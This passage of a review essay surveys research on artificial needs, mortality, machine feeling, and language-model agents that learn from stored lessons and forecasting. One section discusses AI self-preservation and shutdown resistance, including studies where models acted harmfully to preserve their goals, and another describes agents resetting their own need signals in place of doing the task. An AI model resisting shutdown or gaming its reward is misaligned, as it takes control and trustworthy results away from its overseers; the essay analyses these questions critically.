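Man and colleagues describe the results as an advantage of having "skin in the game". Their experiment shows that a network does better in a rapidly changing world if it can adjust how fast it learns, but it doesn't show that the network had to depend on the digits.

A better comparison would be with a program that tests rates of 0.0045, 0.005 and 0.0055 on the last 100 images and adopts the one that works best. It would use the same recent memory and outcome feedback, but no digit would affect it. It might well do better than the self-regulating network, which can test a higher rate only when it classifies an image as a 5 or above. Neither the constant rate nor the random rate can replace this comparison, because neither is chosen based on results.

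Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that automatically adapts the size of each adjustment. They argue that such methods build up information from earlier training, which is out of date once the labels have changed. That may be right, but they could have tested this prediction, and it doesn't count against the simpler program.

The printed algorithm raises another doubt, because a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it, not on its true identity. Suppose the network misreads a 7 as a 1. If the true digit determined the effect, the network could test a lower rate, perform better with it, accept the digit and then get a higher rate, which would be harmful. In the printed algorithm, the network gets the lower rate it tested, so a misreading changes which alternative it tests but can't cause this kind of harm. The experiments ran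 on separate MATLAB code, which might apply the effects differently, so the doubt concerns the published description.

The network is not precarious either, because it doesn't have to keep acting to go on working. If it rejected every digit, its rate would stay at 0.005 and it would be the same as the constant-rate network. It does have a weak endogenous stake, since a bad choice of rate can make it learn less well.

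### Mortality as a reason to generalise

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue for a stronger dependence than this in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They think artificial agents should be vulnerable and mortal. A vulnerable agent can suffer damage to its sensors, motors or decision-making system. A mortal agent is precarious and can't recover once it has failed. Most simulated agents aren't mortal, because the program resets them after they fail.

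Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortality can lead an agent to develop general competence. An agent that has to last a long time in an unpredictable world can't prepare for every danger separately, so its best policy is to keep many options open, which they measure with empowerment. This requires it to understand cause and effect, including how worn sensors or a low battery will limit it later. They expect this causal understanding to carry over to new situations better than habits learned for one task.

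The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites work on simulated agents that try to keep a wide range of future states and actions available. These agents explored freely when they had plenty of energy and went straight to food when they were low on it. That behaviour fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the agents would cope with an unfamiliar task.

An agent that dies for good also cannot learn from its own death, so it has to learn to avoid dying from near misses, imagined outcomes or other agents' failures. A system that engineers can restart can learn from all of these and from its own fatal failures. Mortality might give an agent a reason to model its own condition, but it also takes away some of the best data. With the right penalty for dying, the policy that is best for a mortal agent can also be best for one that survives, as the tiger problem showed.

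### Needs that depend on another agent

Christov-Moore and colleagues extend the argument from an agent's competence to its care for others. Other agents can expand or limit a mortal agent's options, so it often has reason to keep its partners healthy. It may even come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. The researchers suggest that machines with this kind of stake would be easier to trust.

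In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested a simpler version of the idea. They based their first simulation on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which will share food with a neighbour through a mesh. Only one of the two agents, the possessor, has food, and its partner can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The possessor can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which makes its partner's energy high. A run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

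The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In the version with coupled needs, the possessor's total drive is

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food carries a 10 percent risk of raising the possessor's own drive by 2.94, an expected rise of about 0.29. The possessor gains nothing from passing the food without coupling, so it should keep eating. With coupling, it gains half of the partner's relief, or 1.47, so it should share.

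Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions. In the first, the possessors' drive depended only on their own energy. In the second, they could also observe the partner's energy, but it did not affect their drive. In the third, they had coupled needs but could not observe the partner's energy, and in the fourth, they had coupled needs and could observe it. Only possessors with coupled needs learned to share reliably. Those that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could were better at passing it when the partner needed it.

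In a harder version of the task, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a short track and carry it to its partner at the other. It also had to work out its partner's energy from five numbers that served as the partner's emotional expression. The possessor learned to read its own expressions and then applied the same reading to its partner's. Pairs without coupling lasted about 350 steps on average. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so these partners were probably getting almost no food. With coupling and a trained reader, pairs lasted between 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average, depending on what the possessor could observe.

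The experiment separates predicting from valuing. A possessor can have perfect information about its partner's hunger and still let it starve, because the hunger has no weight in its decisions. But Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5, and the possessor could have followed the same formula without needs of its own. They didn't test a possessor rewarded only for its partner's energy. Such a possessor would presumably share at least as readily, and nothing in the results suggests that it would have to be vulnerable to do so.

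The result also weakens the suggestion that care will develop from a shared fate. If the partner starved, the possessor's run ended too. But a possessor that eats at every step keeps its energy high, so its drive never changes and it earns no further reward. It therefore loses no reward when the run ends. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that this possessor was not mortal in their sense, because nothing made it try to keep the run going. A fairer test of their view would be to give it that aim and see whether it learned to share without the coupling.

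The possessor could read its partner's expressions because the same fixed network generated both agents' expressions from their energy levels. Machines and people share no such mechanism, so a machine would need another way to recognise a person's hunger or fear.

### When a learner can satisfy a need directly

A learner with internal needs may find a way to relieve them without making progress on its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built simulated agents that needed to see new things, pick things up and open doors. These needs were meant to help the agents find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero.

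The three needs start at 0.5 each, and the drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An agent that uses the reset action immediately therefore gets a reward of 0.75. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they learned in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it.

The reward favoured reaching the goal over resetting needs repeatedly. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer calculated afterwards that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every layout sampled by using the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal. The learning algorithm failed to find this policy, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset solved the problem in every run.

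In one comparison, agents rewarded only for completing the task learned it in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had needs they could reset learned it in 1 of 20. A designer who rewards an agent for picking up keys and opening doors gives it hints about the task. After Metoyer controlled for these hints, the needs did not help agents explore, even without the reset.

This result is limited as evidence about real dependence because Metoyer's agents had a gauge but no battery. A robot with a real battery would still run out of power after tampering with its gauge, so the trick would eventually harm it. That would not help the people who wanted the robot to unlock the door.

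### An agent said to feel

Animals can also satisfy a need signal without meeting a need, for example by taking drugs. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, and his team want to use such behavior to test whether a machine has feelings. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to meet three needs to stay "alive" in a very simple virtual world. The agent can't observe its simulated body directly, so it infers its most pressing need from limited signals. It then chooses a plan and tracks its confidence that the plan will work. Solms and colleagues propose that feeling physically consists of this changing confidence.

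Solms and colleagues start by arguing, much as the enactivists do, that events can be good or bad for the animal itself. Its needs also differ in kind. An animal in a burning building can't add 8 out of 10 for overheating to 8 out of 10 for suffocation and deal with the total, because getting away from the flames may not give it air. Finally, an animal can attend to only a few needs at a time, and those are the ones it feels. They think any system with these features must have feelings.

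The proposed test is common in animal research. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received cocaine, although the drug meets no nutritional need, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how it feels. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers chose this kind of test as the most convincing single sign of consciousness in a non-human agent. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would keep returning to a place whose signals once meant that a need was about to be met. They do not report running the test, and they say that passing it would prove nothing by itself, since a device with a faulty sensor could behave the same way.

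Their case therefore depends on the mechanism, which doesn't settle the question. A dam controller that estimates the water level from poor gauges also works from its own uncertain model of the world. Adding several needs and a way to rank them would make the controller more like an animal, but someone could accept every detail of that description and still doubt that the controller feels. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) presents a similar simulated agent that looks for "food" and a "friend" in order to "stay alive". Its designers call these terms illustrative, because the agent is a computer program without a body.

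Solms and colleagues also give a reason feeling might be useful. When an animal's instincts fail, it needs to learn that its actions aren't working before they kill it. This is a good reason to give a machine an early warning that its condition is getting worse. But a number could provide that warning, and their argument doesn't show that the machine would have to feel anything.

### Should designers build needs in?

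Supporters of artificial needs hope for machines that are more capable and that care about people. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) suggests that creativity and morality may depend on self-preservation, but it outlines a design without building it. It also counts habits, career goals and even the intention to raise a hand as things the mind regulates like body temperature. If needs are defined this broadly, any system with an assigned objective has them, and the claim that good reasoning requires needs becomes true by definition.

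Christov-Moore and colleagues make a more substantial argument that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world could be more dangerous if it had no stake in that world. But a stake of its own can also put a machine in conflict with the people it works for. Before a storm, a gate controller powered by the dam's turbine has a reason to hold water when the town needs it released. The possessor in Yoshida and Man's simulation has a similar conflict. When both agents are hungry, eating reduces its drive by 2.94 and sharing by 1.47, so it feeds itself first. Designers could give the partner more weight, but they could also write the town's safety into the objective and leave out the machine's needs.

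Robots have to look after their batteries and motors. A rescue robot that doesn't recharge will run out of power and be unable to continue the rescue. But its designers can treat charging as a means to the rescue and have the robot stop protecting itself when the rescue requires that.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in the usual argument that an assigned objective will lead a system to resist shutdown. An agent may have several goals, and staying on may help with one while conflicting with the rest, such as obeying its operators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that an agent that prefers to keep running still needs a policy and the means to prevent its shutdown.

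The evidence from current language models is limited too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak signs of it in both. One study tested 16 models in invented crises where a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive.

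Building in a need to continue would fill much of this gap in the argument, because designers would have given the agent the aim of surviving and nobody would have to infer it. The danger is greatest for an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high. Its empowerment after shutdown is zero, so by that measure being switched off is as bad as being destroyed.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerable agent might resist shutdown. They reply that it may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities, but they cite no experiment that tests this. A safer design would not give the agent a drive to avoid shutdown, so it would lose nothing by stopping. But that agent would no longer be mortal in their sense, so designers would give up whatever benefits mortality was supposed to bring.

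The other objection is that the machine itself could be harmed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, he fears an "explosion" of suffering, because people could copy conscious systems and run them at high speed. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) adds that we have no reliable way to tell whether a system is suffering, which is why supporters of a moratorium appeal to precaution.

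Metzinger gives four conditions, all of which a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a model of itself that makes its states feel like its own. Some of those states must be bad for it, and it must experience them as real, without recognising them as products of its own modelling. If designers reliably prevent any one of these conditions, the system can't suffer.

Few people would worry about the digit classifier, since there is little reason to think it is conscious. The agent that Solms and colleagues describe is a harder case, because they say it registers a threat to its survival as "distressing feelings". If they are right, it is the kind of system that Metzinger wants researchers not to build. Training also involves many failures. In Yoshida and Man's harder task, a million training steps in runs of 350 steps would include nearly 3,000 starvations. These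 are harmless if the agent feels nothing, but a researcher who believes that such an agent does feel has a reason not to train it.

*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) offers a way to keep consciousness while avoiding suffering. It describes suffering as a bad state that one can't wish away, which suggests letting a machine leave such a state whenever it chooses. Metoyer's experiment shows how this could interfere with learning. The reset action was that kind of escape, and with it the agents almost never learned to reach the goal. A small penalty for each reset restored the learning, so designers may be able to offer an escape with a small penalty attached. If the machine could feel, designers would then have to decide how much discomfort was acceptable to make it work.

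## Language models that learn from recorded outcomes

A system can learn from its actions without having needs of its own, such as keeping a battery charged, as long as something records and scores the results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that further progress in AI will have to come mainly from this kind of learning. They think developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve language models.

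They imagine an agent with a single stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice as the results came in. The agent's reward should be grounded in results in the world, such as the person's resting heart rate, because a rater who only reads the advice has to guess whether it will work.

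People can still choose the goal. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask to get fitter and let the system work out which measurements to improve. The system's reward then comes from feedback on how well it meets a goal it was assigned. Their proposal doesn't require the system to depend on the results or feel anything about them.

Sutton made a stronger claim about goals in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. Without a goal, he said, none of the model's outputs count as right or wrong, so it has no way to correct itself once people start using it. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings more reward, so the system can keep correcting itself from experience.

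This argument works better for actions than for predictions. Anyone can check a flood forecast against the gauge at the town bridge, regardless of what they want from the river. Judging whether it was right to open the gates does require a ranking of outcomes, but the company can supply one.

Silver and Sutton also want the experience to be the agent's own, because human records contain only what people have already tried. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. A language model can learn from its results either through training that changes its weights or through software that records the results and shows them to the model later.

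### Knowing the better action and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied how training on results changes a model's choices, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main task, the model chose among coloured buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own average. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could, and its prompt listed its earlier presses and their rewards.

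The models stopped trying new buttons too early and kept pressing the best one they had found so far. When they had ten buttons and could reason in writing before each press, the smallest model tried only 40 percent of the buttons on average, and the two larger models tried 65 percent. The smallest model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its record, even if that button gave poor rewards.

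A standard solution to this problem is a rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound, which gives each button a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here *r̄ₐ* is the button's average payout so far, *nₐ* is how often the player has pressed it, *t* is the total number of presses and *c* controls how much the player explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the player has made 20 presses. A green button pressed 15 times with an average of 0.5 scores about 0.95, while a red one pressed twice with an average of 0.4 scores about 1.62. The player should press red, because two presses are too few to estimate its average payout well. An untried button has an unlimited bonus, so the rule tries every button before it repeats any.

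Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent (64 in the paper's introduction), it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, even though its calculations pointed to a new one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, and it resembles the behaviour of the patients who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them.

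The team then trained the two smaller models by scoring their written reasoning and choices on the rewards from the buttons. Both models came closer to the best possible play. The smallest went from trying about 40 percent of the buttons to about 50 percent. Giving it an extra point for each new button during training raised this to 70 percent. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

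The written reasoning was essential to this improvement. When trained without it, the smallest model barely matched an untrained copy that could reason before pressing. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model but trained the other two.

Training a model on games played by UCB worked even better than training it on its own attempts. Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 UCB games and trained a model to copy them, and it then did about as well as UCB. Training on the model's own attempts still left it performing worse than UCB. This fits Foster and colleagues' theorem on when copying errors need not compound, since UCB follows a fixed rule and the model's input included everything the rule used.

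Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and it is unclear how much of the gap remains in the best current models. Training by reward helped here, and developers now train those models that way on much longer tasks, so the gap may well be smaller. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but left frontier models to later work. The newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had a different gap, between ranking an outcome highly and working harder for it.

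### One failure, step by step

Most users of a language model can't retrain it, so developers often give an agent a store of its past results. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe such a store in *Learning on the Job* and test it on a benchmark where an agent serves bank customers played by another language model. Suppose a customer who travels a lot wants a card with high cash back and no annual fee, and the agent applies for the wrong one.

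1. Software logs the conversation, including the agent's searches and the changes it made to the bank's database.
2. A program compares the database with what it should contain and reports a failure. Where no such program exists, a person or another language model has to judge the attempt.
3. The agent's own model reads the log and the verdict and writes a short rule, in the form "when a customer wants this, do that". If it also receives the correct solution, the rule can name the right card. If it has only the verdict, the rule may only warn against what failed.
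4. The memory service screens out malicious or worthless entries, merges duplicates, and stores the rule with a question that a later agent might ask.
5. When a similar customer turns up, the agent searches the store. The service ranks the rules by relevance and by how useful earlier agents found them.
6. The chosen rules enter the context window as text, next to the customer's messages.

The model's weights don't change during the six steps. When the agent meets the second customer, all it has from the first is a few sentences, which a colleague or a different model could have written. The system also reminds the agent to reread a verified rule before acting, and either follow it or explain why it doesn't apply. This is sensible because models can find the right answer and then ignore it.

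### Gains from stored lessons

Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory software they tested. They gave an agent 97 banking tasks and let it attempt each one four times. The software's memory store started empty and filled up between attempts. A control agent had no memory store, but like the others it could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents.

The open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without the store, 10.3 percent when it learned only whether each attempt had worked, and 17.0 percent when it also received the correct solution after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8 percent without the store to 39.7 percent with solutions. The improvement came after the first attempt, as expected, because the store starts empty. Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth.

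Knowing the outcome helped Mistral much less than receiving the solution. Of the 84 tasks that the control version never solved, the version given only verdicts solved 5 at least once, and the version given solutions solved 22. The most valuable entries in the store therefore contained information the agent had not discovered by acting. But the agent given solutions was less consistent. After solving a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 65 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the agent given only verdicts.

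The agent might have been looking up answers, because it met the same tasks four times. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer talks differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise the situation. Their reply is fair for repeated problems, which are common in customer service, but they did not test the rules on new kinds of task. They also ran each condition only once.

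Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, avoid this problem by testing agents on tasks that were not used to build the memory. Their system practises in a new environment before anyone uses it. One agent explores the environment and invents a task, a second agent (the solver) attempts it, and another model judges the attempt. If the solver fails, a further model writes a lesson from the record, and the solver starts over with the lesson in its context window. The system keeps the lesson only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row, and stops after eight failures.

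Three successes are a better test than one, because a solver can succeed by luck. Suppose that the lessons are useless and the solver has a 30 percent chance of success on each try. After its first failure it can fail seven more times, so the probability that a useless lesson gets through is

$$1-(1-0.3^3)^7 \approx 0.17$$

If one success were enough, the probability would be 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 0.92. The test is weaker for easier tasks. With a 50 percent chance of success on each try, a useless lesson would pass 61 percent of the time.

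The practice improved scores on all three benchmarks. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 44.3 to 60.2 percent. On a customer-service benchmark, it rose from 57.5 to 67.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 31.7 to 36.0 percent on business tasks, but this gain is small compared with the uncertainty.

Edy and colleagues also tested which of the system's steps mattered. When the agent had only notes from exploring AppWorld, without attempts at set tasks, it succeeded 36 to 39 percent of the time, which was worse than with no notes. Adding lessons from the solver's attempts raised the rate to 54.5 percent, and testing those lessons raised it to 59.0 percent. This gives some support to Silver and Sutton, since exploring was no substitute for trying to achieve something and finding out whether it had worked. However, a second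 language model invented the solver's goals, and a third judged whether the solver had met them.

### How stored experience goes wrong

An agent that keeps every record of its past attempts can do worse than one that keeps very few. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with agents that answered questions about hospital records, predicted a car's path and identified attacks on a computer network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Every agent started with 100 to 180 prepared records in memory, and the researchers varied which of its later attempts it stored.

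| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

This happens because agents imitate what they retrieve. The more closely a stored task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Imitation therefore repeats mistakes as well as successes, and the agent may store the new mistakes too. The agent treats its earlier guess as an example to follow, much as a model with self-delusion treats its own action as evidence. Experience without reliable outcome feedback made two of these three agents worse.

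Repeatedly rewriting a model's stored lessons can make them worse, even when the feedback is reliable. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, all from a version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. They had the model write general lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, rewriting the stored lessons after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about 53 percent of the puzzles with the lessons in its context window. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle.

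The decline also appeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory at least some of the time. The model's average success rate was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of rewriting and 38.5 percent after ten rounds.

They then varied the rewriting procedure to find out what had lowered performance. On a longer series of puzzles, an agent that rewrote existing lessons scored 43.2 percent. An agent that could add lessons but not edit old ones scored 50.0 percent, or 70.0 percent if it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones. An agent that kept the original records and wrote no lessons scored highest, at 76.6 percent.

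As the model rewrites a lesson, it drops the conditions under which the lesson applies. In a text-based household game, for instance, some tasks only require the agent to put an object somewhere, while others require it to wash the object first. A lesson that merges the two kinds of task will mislead the agent about one of them. Du's example of this danger was losing the record of the one night when gate 2 jammed.

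Stronger models also declined, but later. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 started at 78 percent without memory, rose to 80 and finished at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48, still above its starting score. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below its starting score.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can relearn a faulty rule after someone has deleted it. An agent that follows the rule leaves behind a record of faulty actions, and if it later draws lessons from that record, it may arrive at the same rule again. The evidence for this is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which could have other causes.

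Their comparison of ways to store experience is more convincing. The researchers tested three models on three benchmarks and averaged the success rates on tasks the agents had not practised. Agents averaged 53.5 percent when they kept raw records and 49.0 percent when they kept only inferred rules. The best design, which averaged 59.9 percent, kept the records, wrote new advice for the current task when past results suggested that this would help, and discarded the advice afterwards. Despite the paper's title, agents with either raw records or rules beat a simple agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

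Simple storage also did well in *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026), which compared 11 memory systems with plain search through the original history. The main tests used questions about lengthy past conversations. Across three models and three benchmarks, the memory systems beat plain search in only 9 of 99 comparisons. They had sometimes dropped the relevant fact, or split it up or reworded it so that a search no longer found it. When one system could also search the original history, its score on one benchmark rose from 73.6 to 82.8 percent.

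Plain search is also a form of memory, so these results don't mean that an agent can do without memory of the past. On one of the benchmarks, models scored between 9 and 18 percent with no access to the conversations, and between 72 and 90 percent with plain search. Results were more mixed for records of completed tasks. Summarised strategies sometimes beat the raw records on websites, but several systems did worse than the raw records when the agent had to operate software tools.

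These findings give some support to the view that reasoning needs episodic memory, because records of particular events were often more useful than general lessons. But such records need not come from the model's own experience. The researchers supplied the solutions that GPT-5.4 turned into bad lessons, and the original solutions would have been just as accurate in any other model's memory.

### Whose experience is it?

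If only a system's own experience were useful to it, lessons from another model's failures should help little or not at all. Edy and colleagues tested this on AppWorld. They had solvers from three model families each build a bank of lessons, then gave every bank to every solver. The table shows how many percentage points each bank added to each solver's success rate.

| Whose attempts produced the lessons | GPT-5.4-mini reads them | Qwen3.6-35B reads them | DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads them |
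|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +15.9 | +16.1 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +16.8 | +29.3 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.4 | +14.5 | +3.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained about as much from Qwen's lessons as from its own. DeepSeek gained more on average from either of the other models' banks than from its own, but its scores varied a lot, and it had little room to improve because it already solved 80.6 percent of the tasks without memory. Qwen, by contrast, gained 29.3 points from its own bank and only 16.1 from the better of the other two.

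On average across the three models, a model's own lessons added about 16 points and borrowed lessons added about 12. The difference comes entirely from Qwen. For the other two models, own lessons added about 9 points on average and borrowed lessons about 10.

The difference in Qwen's result is much larger than the measurement error, so it needs an explanation. Lessons may work best when they address the particular mistakes of the model that uses them. The system wrote Qwen's lessons after Qwen had failed and kept those that helped Qwen succeed, so they probably suited its weaknesses. If so, the lessons need to be about the model that uses them, but that model doesn't have to write them.

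The lessons in Qwen's own bank came from an observer, a larger Qwen model that had read the solver's failed attempts. The quality of the bank may also partly explain the result, since Qwen's lessons were the most useful for GPT-5.4-mini too. Edy and colleagues built only one bank for each family, so a second set of practice sessions might give a different pattern.

GPT-5.4-mini's memory added 6.9 points when the model invented the tasks, judged the attempts and wrote the lessons itself, compared with 15.9 when a larger model helped. Replacing its own failures with Qwen's did not reduce the gain.

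Tablan and colleagues also had their two models exchange finished stores, which neither model could then add to. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4 percent without memory to 28.9 percent with Sonnet's store, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with Mistral's. The weaker model's lessons helped the stronger one because each had solved some tasks that the other hadn't.

Mistral's average of 17.0 percent with its own store can't be compared fairly with its result using Sonnet's store, because its own store was empty on the first attempt and Sonnet's was full from the start. By its fourth attempt, when its own store was nearly complete, Mistral solved about 24 percent of the tasks. Sonnet solved about 49 percent on its fourth attempt with its own store. Both models therefore did better with Sonnet's store, apparently because it covered more of the tasks. While building their stores,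 Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, and Mistral solved only 7 that Sonnet never solved without memory.

The stores also contained lessons from the correct solutions that the researchers had supplied after failures. Some of the rules passed between the models therefore came from supplied answers, so the headline numbers are weaker evidence about sharing experience than they appear. Even with these lessons, a model succeeded only about 31 percent of the time on tasks where the other model's store should have contained a working rule. It may have failed to find the rule, failed to see that the rule applied, or found it and acted differently.

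*MemCollab*, a 2026 paper cited by Tablan and colleagues, found that a model can perform worse with memory copied from another model than with no memory, because the entries include habits that suited only the model that wrote them. Likewise, He and colleagues found that changing the model that reads the stored memory altered scores more for many memory systems than for plain search. An entry that one model wrote as a reminder may leave out information that another model needs.

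The recorded experience doesn't have to come from a language model. Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, filled an agent's memory with moments from five games of *StarCraft II*, a war-strategy game, all won by a program that follows fixed rules. With this memory, GPT-4-turbo won 75 percent of its games against a medium-strength opponent, compared with 60 percent for an earlier language-model agent. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 20 games and the two agents differed in other ways as well. The new agent could also carry out a retrieved move directly, so some of its play came from the program rather than from GPT-4-turbo.

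These results, together with the success of copying UCB, count against the claim that a system can learn only from its own experience. They don't test episodic memory in the full sense, because none of the models remembered anything as having happened to it. Whether a model reads its "own" lessons or borrowed ones, it starts with the same weights and some extra text. Zare would say that neither kind of text gives the model a history of its own. If so, a system can learn from recorded outcomes without having such a history.

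Silver and Sutton could accept much of this. Every useful bank of lessons began with an agent trying something, and an agent in a situation nobody has recorded must make the first attempt itself. These benchmarks also don't test their claim that experience will take AI beyond human knowledge, because people already know the answers to the tasks.

Short written lessons are also the easiest kind of experience to share. A sentence can warn any agent that a search tool returns only the first page of results. It would be harder to explain in a sentence how a heavy gate responds in a flood, or what the kittens learned by walking. An agent might have to practise such a skill until its weights changed. Another agent with the same design could then copy the weights, but one with a different design would have to learn the skill another way.

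The stream of experience that Silver and Sutton describe would also be far longer than any in these tests. Edy and colleagues found that more than half of the benefit on AppWorld came from the first five practice sessions, and that performance fell when practice continued beyond 90 sessions. A health assistant that followed someone for years would collect much more experience than that. The methods that work best now keep the original records, so the assistant would have more and more of them to search.

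## Deployed systems: forecasting, memory products and long-running agents

The experiments on stored lessons used tasks whose answers people already knew. In forecasting tournaments, entrants predict events that haven't happened yet, so they can't look up the results. Language models now compete against people in these tournaments, and a model loses nothing if its forecast is wrong. The tournaments are the closest thing to a public test of whether a system with no stake in events can predict them well.

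### How to score a forecast

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, bases its rankings on the Brier score. For a single question this is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of a flood scores 0.49 if the flood comes and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

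The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but announces *p*. The score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces, so she does best by setting *p* equal to *q*. The formula doesn't include how terrible the flood would be. A developer who trains a system on this score assigns it an objective that concerns only accuracy.

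Entrants to ForecastBench answer different questions at different times, so the organisers adjust the scores for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the adjusted scale runs from 0 to 100 percent, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best model 0.017 Brier points behind them, or about a year of progress, and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, a few months ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and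 Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and retrieves recent material, filtering out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls the program that takes a model through such steps a "scaffold".

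Half of the benchmark's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as economic statistics and share prices. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on those too.

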